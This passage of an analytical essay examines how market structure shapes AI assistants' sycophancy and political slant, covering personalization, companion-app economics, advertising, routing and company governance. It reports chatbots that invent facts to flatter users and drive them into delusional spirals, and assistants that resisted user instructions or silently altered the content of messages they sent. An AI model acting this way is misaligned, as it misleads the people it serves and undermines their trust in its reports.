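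The analysis is still useful evidence that chatbots' answers are more moderate than hardliners' opinions. This is compatible with the findings on pandering. If a chatbot's default answer is −2 but it answers 4 to a user at 10, it has moved a long way toward the user while staying much closer to the center than the user is. This kind of tilting slows convergence without reversing it, which fits the experiment where real people's decisions converged after ordinary AI advice. But a general left–right scale could miss Egorov and Sonin's case, in which people with different politics start out agreeing on a fact and then come to disagree about it.

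### Government pressure and companies' own tests

Government buyers, as well as consumers, can influence models' politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. Guidance issued that December calls for models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral by default. Under the guidance, developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments, except those "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", as quoted in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

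Because the federal government is a large customer, this gives companies a reason not to take opposite political sides. It does much less to stop an assistant from leaning toward each user's views, because the exception allows slant that the user asks for. Hall worries that companies will use people's history to guess what they want and quietly personalize the answers.

The order does not seem to have removed the left lean, judging by the Post's results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* warns that exaggerated reports of that lean could help the president coerce companies into skewing answers in his favor. The order would then bias every model toward one side, though it was meant to secure neutrality.

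The sources a model can access can also slant its political answers. Stanford APARC, a research center on Asia, describes a study by Hall and Sho Miyazaki of voting advice in Japan. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could access. Models from different companies can therefore share a slant if they rely on similar sources, without any company choosing it or users demanding it.

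Companies have publicly committed to neutrality, as Miyazaki and Hall note, and some have published their own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each give their models a set of political prompts and use AI to score the answers. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias, while Anthropic measures *even-handedness* and has publicly released its test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 also covers how well the model presents opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer.

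Hall, who discloses paid advisory work for Meta on unrelated matters, objects that a model may not detect a bias it shares. In Hall's research, AI ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans. Agreement was higher in the replication of the Post's test, where GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels. But checking whether an answer includes arguments from both sides is easier than judging how slanted it will seem to readers.

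Test results can depend as much on who appears to be asking as on who scores the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend repeating each test with different stated user identities and reporting how much the answers change. If only the default answers are tested, a model could score well on even-handedness and still tell Democrats and Republicans different things.

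## Checking for capture of small groups of users

An assistant with memory and adjustable settings can have a different personality for each user, so a company could give a few people far more validation than others get without the others noticing. A specialist company could also build its whole product for such people.

### When each user is a separate market

Mullainathan and Shleifer's published results cover only newspapers that print one report for all their readers. Extending their model to two rival assistants that can both personalize implies that competition lowers the price but does not change the slant. The user who believes that a law created 8,000 jobs, when the evidence shows that it created none, gets a report of 2 from both companies, at a price close to cost.

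This assumes that both companies know what the user believes. Suppose instead that only company A knows, from past conversations, and company B offers the unslanted report, which suits the average user best. For a user who believes *b*, A's tailored report is worth *b*²/4 more than B's, so A can charge that much more.

| User believes | A reports | B reports | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
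| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

A's memory gives it the largest advantage over B with users whose beliefs are furthest from the evidence, so even a general assistant could profit most from its most mistaken users. But a user can remove this advantage by telling B what they think. Törnberg and Schimmel's tests found that a few words about the user's politics were enough to shift a model's answers.

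### Why leaving an assistant can be costly

Other losses are harder to make up. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that someone who changes assistants loses the old one's tailored memory and has to teach the new one their preferences. It adds that leaving is also psychologically harder if the old assistant has information about their relationship troubles and how they cope. The paper proposes these effects from theory and doesn't measure them.

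Suppose leaving A would cost the user who believes 8 16 units. A can then charge this user 16 more than B for the same report, or match B's price and change the report. Reports of 0 and 4 are each worth 16 less to the user than the favorite report of 2, so A could move to either without losing the user. Switching costs thus let a company be either more honest or more slanted than the user would like, and competition no longer determines which it chooses.

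Companies may spend some of these later profits on attracting users. If A expects to earn an extra 16 from a user once they have settled in, it can afford to spend up to 16 on winning them, perhaps by offering free months. The maker of an assistant that is already free can't do this, so it may try to make the first few weeks especially pleasant instead.

It is unclear how large switching costs are in practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can do most of the work of moving between services, so the main remaining cost is losing the history that a user can't export. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) leaves open whether people who use only one assistant do so because it is better or because they are stuck with it.

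Memory doesn't always make an assistant more agreeable. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that contested a user's new instruction based on what they had learned about that user. Some resisted openly, while others completed the task but changed the content, so the message they sent was not faithful to the user's request.

### A model in which personalization helps users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more favorable conclusion. In its game, each company commits to a separate rule for how its model will converse with each user. Each user then picks the company whose model helps them most, has a conversation with it and makes a decision. The companies don't charge users, but they care what users do, as a drug maker cares what doctors prescribe.

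The main assumption, *weak market alignment*, has two parts. First, each company's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's decision. Second, each user's payoff is approximately a weighted sum of the amounts the companies get from that user, with no negative weights. No single company has to want exactly what the user wants, as long as a weighted combination of the companies' interests comes close to the user's.

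Under this assumption, every user does nearly as well in any equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information all the companies share. To see why, suppose a user's payoff is the sum of what two companies get from that user's decision. The current advice gives the companies 3 and 1, so the user gets 4, but better advice would give the user 6. If neither company gained from the better advice, they would get at most 3 and 1, and the user would get at most 4. At least one company must therefore gain by offering the better advice, and the user will switch to that company.

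Without personalization, the same assumption can lead to useless advice. In one of the paper's examples, simplified here, each company gets 0.25 if its favored user makes a correct decision and 0.75 if the other user, lacking information, does nothing. A company with a single public model has to inform both users or neither. It gets 0.25 if it informs both and 0.75 if it informs neither, so both companies reveal nothing. If they can personalize, each informs its favored user, and both users learn the truth. Each company then gets only 0.25, but neither can gain by being the only one to stop informing its user.

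Personalization can also protect other users from a profitable minority. Collina and colleagues show that when a new user with arbitrary preferences joins the personalized game, existing users keep their guarantees, which they may lose if everyone shares one public model. In the paper's example, the company wants the newcomer to remain uninformed, so it withholds information from everyone, and the original user's payoff falls from 1 to two-thirds. A company that offers only one AI personality might similarly make it flatter everyone more to please a few lucrative customers.

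The result is more favorable than that of the newspaper derivation mainly because it assumes different users. Collina and colleagues' users find out how well each AI model serves them, reason perfectly, care only about making good decisions and can leave freely. Competition gives users what they want in both analyses, but part of what the user who believes 8 wants is agreement.

The guarantee also fails if all the companies profit from longer conversations and none profits from better decisions, because no weighted sum of their payoffs will then match the user's.

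Collina and colleagues tested their assumption on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Combinations of more models matched the groups' opinions better, although very conservative people were the hardest ideological group to match. But the test counts a group as well served when a model gives the answers its members already favor, so a set of models that repeated each group's beliefs back to it would pass easily.

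### What companion apps earn

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a *companion chatbot* as a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. Such apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026).

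The best-documented company is Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, it had 20 million monthly users in early 2025 and made most of its revenue by charging $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls. The table uses figures from its chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2026 figures are averages for January through August.

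| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| Total revenue at its peak | 5.3 |

At $9.99 each, $2.8 million a month is equivalent to about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of 20 million users. If both revenue peaks came at about the same time, the company got roughly half of its revenue from this small group and so depended heavily on it. However, these subscribers may have been paying for voice calls rather than validation.

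Their payments didn't cover the company's costs. Computing alone cost more than the company ever earned in a month, even after the bill had fallen by half. The company also blamed legal and regulatory problems, including lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had led their children to harm themselves. But the company said in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without these problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

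The losses seem to have come from the many people who paid nothing, rather than from heavy use by subscribers. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that the service handled over a billion queries a day. At that volume, the 2026 computing bill comes to about 0.023 cents a query, so a subscriber could send over 1,400 queries a day before costing more in computing than they paid. This estimate is rough, because the volume may have changed during the year. If free users did cause the losses, the company would have had a strong reason to please its subscribers.

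Most users were not locked in. Character.AI told the court that it had about 163 million current and past users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Only about 12 million were still active each month when it filed for bankruptcy. The company's December announcement put the winning bid for the app at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The sale covers 21 million user accounts and still needs a court hearing (The News International, 2026, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*). The bid comes to about $1.50 an account, including the brand and the AI models. A buyer who expected captive customers would presumably have paid more, though the company's legal troubles must also have lowered the price.

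A small group of users can still bring in more revenue than a large one. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a general assistant called Doubao with over 200 million daily users and a companion app called Maoxiang with 1 million to 3 million monthly users. Maoxiang earned more on iPhones in China in the first quarter of 2026 than Doubao or any other generative AI app, according to Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026). It sells subscriptions, a virtual currency and paid story chapters, and one user spent nearly 1,000 yuan (about $140) in three months. The team that runs Maoxiang may well depend on these users, though ByteDance as a whole doesn't, since the app has earned only about $22 million on iPhones since its launch in 2024.

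Maoxiang's pricing also gives it a different incentive from a flat subscription. A flat-rate subscriber who talks for five hours a day costs more to serve than one who talks for ten minutes, but pays no more. With a virtual currency or advertising, longer use can bring in more money. Character.AI also moved in this direction, adding advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

Less is known about Replika and xAI. Sacra describes Replika as much smaller than Character.AI but earning more revenue per user, because it relies more on subscriptions. xAI offers companions inside Grok, its general assistant, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of Grok's revenue comes from them.

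Users can react strongly when an AI companion changes. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users described the change as losing a partner. The next month it restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. OpenAI also brought back GPT-4o for paying users who missed it, but later retired the model. A company with over a billion other users risks less by disappointing such a group.

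### How long conversations can produce false beliefs

A chatbot's heaviest users may also be most at risk from its flattery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a user who wants only the truth and reasons perfectly from their beliefs about the chatbot.

The user is deciding between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In each round, the user voices one of the claims, more often the one they currently think is more likely. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. For an impartial reply, the chatbot mentions one of them at random, while for a sycophantic reply it mentions whatever best supports the claim the user just voiced, even if that means inventing a fact. The user then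 updates their belief.

If the user trusts the chatbot, each fact multiplies the user's odds for the claim it supports by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% becomes more than 99% sure of a claim after seeing twelve more facts for it than for the other claim. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. They call a conversation a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds.

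Users almost never spiraled with an impartial chatbot. Spirals became significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiraled, because they became certain of whichever claim they happened to voice first.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In this setup, an impartial chatbot mentions a fact in favor of the false claim 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that uses only true facts can do so 64% of the time when the user voices that claim, because only one of its two facts has to support the claim. The user then becomes more likely to voice the claim again, which makes the chatbot more likely to support it.

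Users who were warned about sycophancy also spiraled much less often. They estimated how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its replies accordingly. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, spirals became rarer because the sycophancy was easier to detect. Warned users did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things than with one that also made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to recognize.

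This is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people with opposite leanings moved closer together after talking to a chatbot. Their study measured averages after a few minutes of conversation, while spirals affect a minority and take time. In the simulation, nobody can reach 99% in fewer than 12 rounds, so a test of short conversations would miss every spiral.

The simulated user has no friends, doctor or newspaper to consult, so we can't tell from the results how common spirals are among real people. Chandra and colleagues cite a support group that had documented almost 300 cases, a small number compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, though many cases probably go unreported. They also describe two men who came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling.

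### Heavy users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI's automated analysis of over 3 million conversations found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In an experiment, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way around.

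Later that year, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. Even if each of them had brought in ten times as much revenue as an average user, together they would have supplied only about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue from users. The true number of attached users may be higher, because attachment doesn't always show in what people write. But it would have to be many times higher for OpenAI to depend on these users as Character.AI depended on its subscribers.

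OpenAI therefore seems to have little financial reason to design ChatGPT around its most attached users. But a model trained to please the average user may still be dangerous for someone who talks to it all day.

### Is companionship a legitimate taste?

Serving a small group well isn't capture in itself. On Hotelling's line, people with unusual tastes benefit when a company moves closer to them, and a specialist may be the only company willing to do so. For instance, *Always There. Yours for a Subscription*, by Ruchica S, describes Indian services that advertise companionship in local languages at local prices.

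Most adults who use a companion app know that they are talking to software. They may want comfort, practice at conversation or fun. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Much of this use passes the test of whether users would still want the product if they knew how it differed from a candid one.

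The strongest reason for doubt is that a companion can change what its users want. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used a neutral one. Someone in that position may want the chatbot more each month because it has made the alternatives seem worse. They could sincerely say they prefer it while wishing they had never started using it.

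Age also matters, because a 14-year-old's choice of AI companion is much weaker evidence of an informed preference than an adult's. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts belong to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Companionship also doesn't require sycophancy. A companion can be affectionate and still tell a user that a plan is dangerous, as a good friend would. The experiments on warmth suggest that this is possible but takes deliberate work. A company has more reason to do that work if customers stay because the companion benefits them than if they stay because they find it hard to leave.

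## Market structures that could reward honesty

Market structure partly determines whether a company profits from helping its customers or merely from keeping them. The main factors are who pays for the assistant, how many assistants a person consults, how easily people can leave, and who controls the company. Changing one of these usually removes only one reason to pander.

### Subscriptions and delayed rewards

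A flat monthly fee gives a company no direct reason to prolong conversations. The company also earns part of its revenue only if the user renews, and by then the user may know whether the advice was any good.

In the reputation model, a source that is right 60% of the time reports honestly if the user has at least a 58% chance of learning the truth before the source is rewarded. Suppose the user has a 10% chance of learning it each week. The cumulative chance is only 34% after four weeks, so a company that depends on monthly renewals would still misreport some unwelcome evidence. It reaches 61% after nine weeks, so a company that depends on quarterly renewals would report honestly.

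Subscriptions reward honesty only if the company shapes its model to win renewals rather than thumbs-up clicks. They also don't change users' preference for being agreed with. A reader who believes that a law created 8,000 jobs, when it created none, will still pay more for a report that it created some than for an honest report that it created none.

### What advertisers do to accuracy

Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people talking and to steer them toward products. Its effect on accuracy is less obvious. *What Do the Papers Sell?* (Ellman and Germano, 2006) models newspapers whose readers all want accuracy but whose advertisers want less of it on certain subjects. A report on global warming, for instance, may make readers less receptive to car advertisements. Rival advertisers share this interest, because a health report that puts people off smoking hurts every tobacco company.

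In Ellman and Germano's model, a monopoly newspaper that earns little from advertising reports everything, because readers will pay for it. As advertising grows, the newspaper cuts accuracy to the lowest level that keeps enough readers. In one example, accuracy falls from 1 to 3/8 and the newspaper becomes free.

With two newspapers, heavy advertising has the opposite effect. Suppose two free papers, A and B, compete for 100 readers who all want a certain story. Advertisers pay $10 per reader to a paper that prints the story and $14 to one that leaves it out. If the papers make the same choice, they split the readers. If only one prints the story, all the readers choose that paper. The table gives A's revenue first and B's second.

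| | B prints the story | B omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **A prints the story** | $500, $500 | $1,000, $0 |
| **A omits it** | $0, $1,000 | $700, $700 |

Each newspaper earns more by printing the story, whatever the other does, so both print it, although both would earn more if neither did. This is the reverse of the game in which two AI companies both flatter, because these readers recognize the better product and choose it. Ellman and Germano find that a little advertising isn't enough to produce this result. Newspapers that earn most of their money from sales may still differ in accuracy to avoid a price war, as companies do in Shaked and Sutton's model of quality.

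Advertisers can undo the result by threatening to pull their ads from any paper that prints the story. Printing it then earns nothing, so both papers omit it. In Ellman and Germano's example, such threats eventually bring both papers back down to the monopoly level of 3/8. Ellman and Germano cite a letter in which Chrysler told a hundred newspapers and magazines to warn it of any "provocative or offensive" content before publication.

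Papers can also use advertising money to compete on something other than accuracy. If readers value the story at $3, a paper that omits it can give each reader a $3.50 coupon, win all 100 and still earn $10.50 from each. An AI company could similarly offer free users more messages or a faster model instead of better answers.

The favorable result depends on readers wanting accuracy and being able to recognize it. If they can't detect bias at all, Ellman and Germano's model predicts as much bias as advertisers want. If users mistake agreement for accuracy, advertising raises the reward for flattery. Suppose flattery wins a company 10 extra users but costs it $100 in damage to its reputation. The company loses $80 if each user is worth $2, but gains $400 if each is worth $50.

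### From party newspapers to independent ones

*The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2006), by Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin, describes how politicians funded American newspapers for much of the nineteenth century and used them for publicity. The share of urban daily papers independent of any party rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920. The researchers also compared coverage of two corruption scandals, Crédit Mobilier in the early 1870s and Teapot Dome in the 1920s, and found much less bias and charged language in the later coverage. They attribute these changes to larger scale and stronger competition, which advances in newsprint and newspaper production made possible.

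An invented example shows why scale would matter. Suppose a party offers a newspaper $10,000 a year for coverage that would drive away a fifth of its readers, and each reader is worth $5. A paper with 5,000 readers would accept because it would lose only $5,000 in readers, while one with 50,000 readers would refuse because it would lose $50,000.

This history suggests that commercial revenue, including advertising, can make a news source less dependent on more partisan funders. It is weaker evidence that such revenue improves accuracy, because an independent paper can still reflect its readers' prejudices, and much else changed in those 50 years. The mechanism also depends on slant driving some readers away, but an assistant that tilts its answers toward each user's views may drive away hardly anyone, however many users it has.

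### ChatGPT's advertisements and Anthropic's pledge

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. More than 100,000 advertisers now use the service, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate may partly reflect a seasonal peak.

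OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Advertising therefore supplies about 4% of revenue at its pre-holiday rate and 6% at its later rate.

These shares are small partly because each free user brings in little money. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now has more than 100 million paying users, which leaves roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. $2 billion a year spread over them comes to less than $2 each. Someone who pays even $5 a month brings in as much as about 33 free users. For now, OpenAI has a much stronger financial reason to turn free users into subscribers than to keep them talking to show them ads. That could change, since the advertising rate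 tripled in about three months.

Anthropic has pledged not to carry any advertisements. Its *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. It argues that even separate, clearly marked advertisements would reward the company when users spend more time and return often, although "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". Anthropic leaves open the possibility that it will need to revisit the decision, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

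So far Anthropic has kept its pledge on advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, finds no advertising business in the company's October filing for its public share sale. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and usage-based fees for its models. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the share sale and the company's large financial commitments could test the pledge.

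A company that gives up advertising can still have reasons to prolong use. If it charges by usage, it earns more when its model writes longer answers or takes more steps than a task needs. Business customers are likely to notice the extra charges, which gives them some protection, but they can't tell from the bill whether the answers were honest.

### Employers who bear the cost of mistakes

When an employer buys an assistant for its staff, the employer pays for mistakes caused by flattery that its employees enjoy. For example, an employee may like hearing that a contract is sound, but the employer loses money if it isn't.

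Employers can also detect problems that individuals can't. Suppose flattery raises an assistant's error rate from 2% to 4%. An employee who asks 50 questions will see about two mistakes instead of one, which could easily be bad luck. An employer that keeps records for 1,000 such employees will see about 2,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. It can also test several assistants on old cases before buying one. Employers can therefore supply the feedback that makes honesty profitable in the reputation model.

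This part of the market is large and growing. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 Anthropic customers each spend more than $100,000. Together they must spend at least $1.19 billion, though this minimum doesn't show their share of the company's revenue.

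There is little direct evidence that business buyers get more candid models. If a company surveys its staff and renews whichever assistant they like best, the people who enjoy the flattery are still making the choice. The assistant may also praise the strategy of the executive who signs the contract. And employers have their own interests, so an employee who asks about unpaid overtime might get a more honest answer from an assistant the employer didn't choose.

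Employers also have little reason to test how an assistant advises someone about a quarrel with a partner, a subject on which sycophancy is more common than on technical ones. If an AI company trains one model for everyone, business demand for accuracy could still improve the advice that consumers get. But the company could use separate instructions to make its consumer app more agreeable.

### Competing companies with different aims

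A user can also benefit from companies whose goals all differ from the user's. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reason much as they do in their model of personalization, but in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* the user can consult several AI models before deciding.

Again, some weighted average of the companies' payoffs has to come close to the user's. With two companies, this means that

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + *c* = *u*, to within an error of *ε*

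for every decision the user might make and every state of the world. Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the companies' payoffs and *u* is the user's. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ can't be negative and add up to 1, and *c* is a constant.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults models that drug companies have made or sponsored. To add hypothetical numbers, suppose there are two drugs, X and Y. Half the patients gain 8 from X and 4 from Y, and the other half gain 4 from X and 8 from Y. The models can identify which drug is better for each patient, but the doctor can't. Company A cares about patients' health but also gains 3 when the doctor prescribes X and loses 3 when the doctor prescribes Y. Company B has the opposite bias. The table shows average payoffs per patient.

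| What the doctor does | Patients | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribes X | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Always prescribes Y | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Learns which drug suits each patient | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If A were the only company and an uninformed doctor would prescribe X, A would reveal nothing, because it gets 9 from an uninformed doctor and only 8 from an informed one. But B gets only 3 when the doctor is uninformed, so it gains by telling the truth. B would gain even more by pushing Y on nearly everyone, but then A would gain by telling the truth. The companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their payoffs always equals the patients' payoff. This means that at least one company gains by informing the doctor whenever patients get less than 8, so no misleading arrangement can be an equilibrium.

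Collina and colleagues prove this more generally. If a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which decision is best, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with such a model. The doctor has to know how each model tends to behave and reason correctly from what it reveals, but doesn't have to trust either company or know which one is telling the truth out of self-interest. The paper also proves weaker guarantees for users who sometimes choose a worse option by mistake, and for users who evaluate all the models first and then rely on just one.

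### Why the argument fails when every company gains from flattery

Suppose a user is deciding whether to go ahead with a weak business plan. The user's payoff is 8 from dropping it and 4 from going ahead. Companies A and B both earn more if the user goes ahead, perhaps because business owners ask more questions.

| User's decision | User | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
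| Goes ahead | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Drops the plan | 8 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Dropping the plan raises the user's payoff by 4 but lowers A's and B's payoffs by 3 each, so any weighted average of the two also falls by 3. Without C, the best choice of *c* therefore leaves an error of 3.5, and the theorem guarantees the user only 8 − 7 = 1, which is less than the user would get by going ahead with the plan. Neither A nor B gains by discouraging the user, and adding a hundred companies with the same payoffs would make no difference.

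Company C changes the outcome if a bank pays for its assistant and loses money when a borrower's business fails. If C's payoff gets a weight of 7/11 and the other two share the remaining 4/11, the weighted average rises by exactly 4 when the user drops the plan, as does the user's own payoff. The condition now holds exactly, and C gains by explaining the plan's flaw. C might be too pessimistic about good plans, but A and B would have a reason to defend them.

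The number of companies matters less than whether they make money in different ways. Ten assistants that all depend on monthly subscriptions and user ratings may be less useful to someone who wants honest advice than two assistants, one of them from a company that loses money when its advice is bad.

The paper's experiments support the narrower claim that combining models helps when their errors can cancel out. In one experiment, the researchers rephrased a prompt in 100 ways to create models with slightly different moral judgments, then compared them with the original on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination matched the original much better than any single model did. But rephrasing produces errors in many directions, while flattery is an error that companies share. All 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison leaned toward the user, so any weighted average of them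 does too.

### Consulting a second assistant

Using several competing assistants, which economists call *multi-homing*, helps only to the extent that the assistants fail in different ways. Suppose each of two assistants overlooks the fatal flaw in a plan 40% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 16% of the time. If they fail in the same cases, for example whenever the user clearly hopes the plan will work, both miss it 40% of the time.

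Someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover the truth by pooling their facts, so it matters whether competition produces opposing sources. Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson examined this in *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (2014), a study of American newspapers in the early twentieth century. Households preferred papers that shared their politics, and papers used their political affiliation to set themselves apart from competitors. Their estimated model implies that competition increased the diversity of views on offer, but that the market still supplied less than would have been best.

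The study measured which party each paper supported, not how accurate it was, so two papers that supported different parties could both have been badly slanted. Even this much diversity may not carry over to AI, because companies' models mostly lean the same way by default and then shift toward the views of whoever is asking. A Republican who consults two personalized assistants may get the Republican side from both, whereas a town with a Republican paper and a Democratic one gave every reader the chance to see both sides.

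Using several assistants (multi-homing) also takes effort, and people who think their flattering assistant is objective may not look for a second opinion. A tool that automatically sent important questions to a second model would save that effort. Leaving out the user's history and stated opinion would keep the second model from tailoring its answer to them, as both models would otherwise do.

### Portable memory

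If users could take an assistant's memory to a rival, a company could no longer keep those users just because the rival would have to start from nothing. It would have to serve them well by their own standards.

Those standards may include agreement. As leaving gets easier, the reader who believes 8 and would most like a report of 2 will accept a narrower range of reports.

| Cost of leaving | Reports that keep the reader |
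|---|---|
| 16 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 0 | Only 2 |

Lower switching costs protect the reader from a company that wants to report 4, perhaps to please a sponsor or prolong a conversation, but they also prevent a company from reporting an honest 0. Portable memory therefore helps most when users want accurate answers and their current assistant exploits them. When users want agreement, it makes a candid company easier to leave.

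If the transferred memory includes a user's politics, a new assistant can tailor its slant to them from the first message. Users would be safer if they could transfer practical details, such as allergies and current projects, without also transferring a record of their opinions.

### Routing questions among models

Some OpenRouter customers use software that picks a model for each question. This goes further than portable memory because a candid model no longer has to be someone's favorite companion to stay in use. The software can send it medical and financial questions and send small talk to a warmer model.

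Buyers who can switch models easily seem to react quickly to quality. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 won 5.9% of spending by customers who connect their own software to AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Early testers had complained that GPT-6.2 was hard to work with. These figures don't isolate the effect of honesty, but they suggest that a reputation for bad answers can reduce sales when customers can switch easily.

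Whether a router rewards honesty depends on how it chooses between models. Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering model to a candid one that is right more often. If users choose for themselves, the candid model keeps 40% of them. If a router sends every question to the model with more thumbs-up clicks, the candid model gets no questions, but if the router goes by checked results, the candid model gets them all. Routing thus strengthens the effect of whichever measure of quality the router uses. Checked results are easy to get for code but scarce for personal advice, so the router's operator would be most tempted to rely on clicks where they mislead most. The operator could also accept payment for sending questions to a particular model, which would bring back the problem with advertisers.

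### Owners who accept losing users

The other structures try to make honesty profitable, but an owner with goals besides profit could choose honesty even when flattery would earn more. In the two-company game, a company that stays candid while its rival flatters has 40 users instead of 50. Suppose each user brings in 10 more than they cost to serve, and developing the model costs 350. The candid company's profit falls from 150 to 50, which an owner committed to honesty might accept. With only 30 users, it would lose 50 and eventually have to raise money or change its policy. Its rival would also keep flattering the other users unless both companies agreed not to flatter.

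Anthropic is the most prominent test of such control. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees vote through a special share that gives them no financial stake. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust helps to nominate the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to consent.

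The trust can therefore count on three votes and may need the founders' cooperation for a fourth. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. For now, Anthropic's willingness to give up users for the sake of candor depends mostly on its founders.

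Even a stronger trust would be poorly suited to preventing flattery. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, notes that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and would have to go to the effort of removing directors. A company can become more sycophantic through many small changes to training, each too minor to reach the board. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether companies will loosen their models' restrictions as they face Chinese competitors whose models will probably tell people whatever they want.

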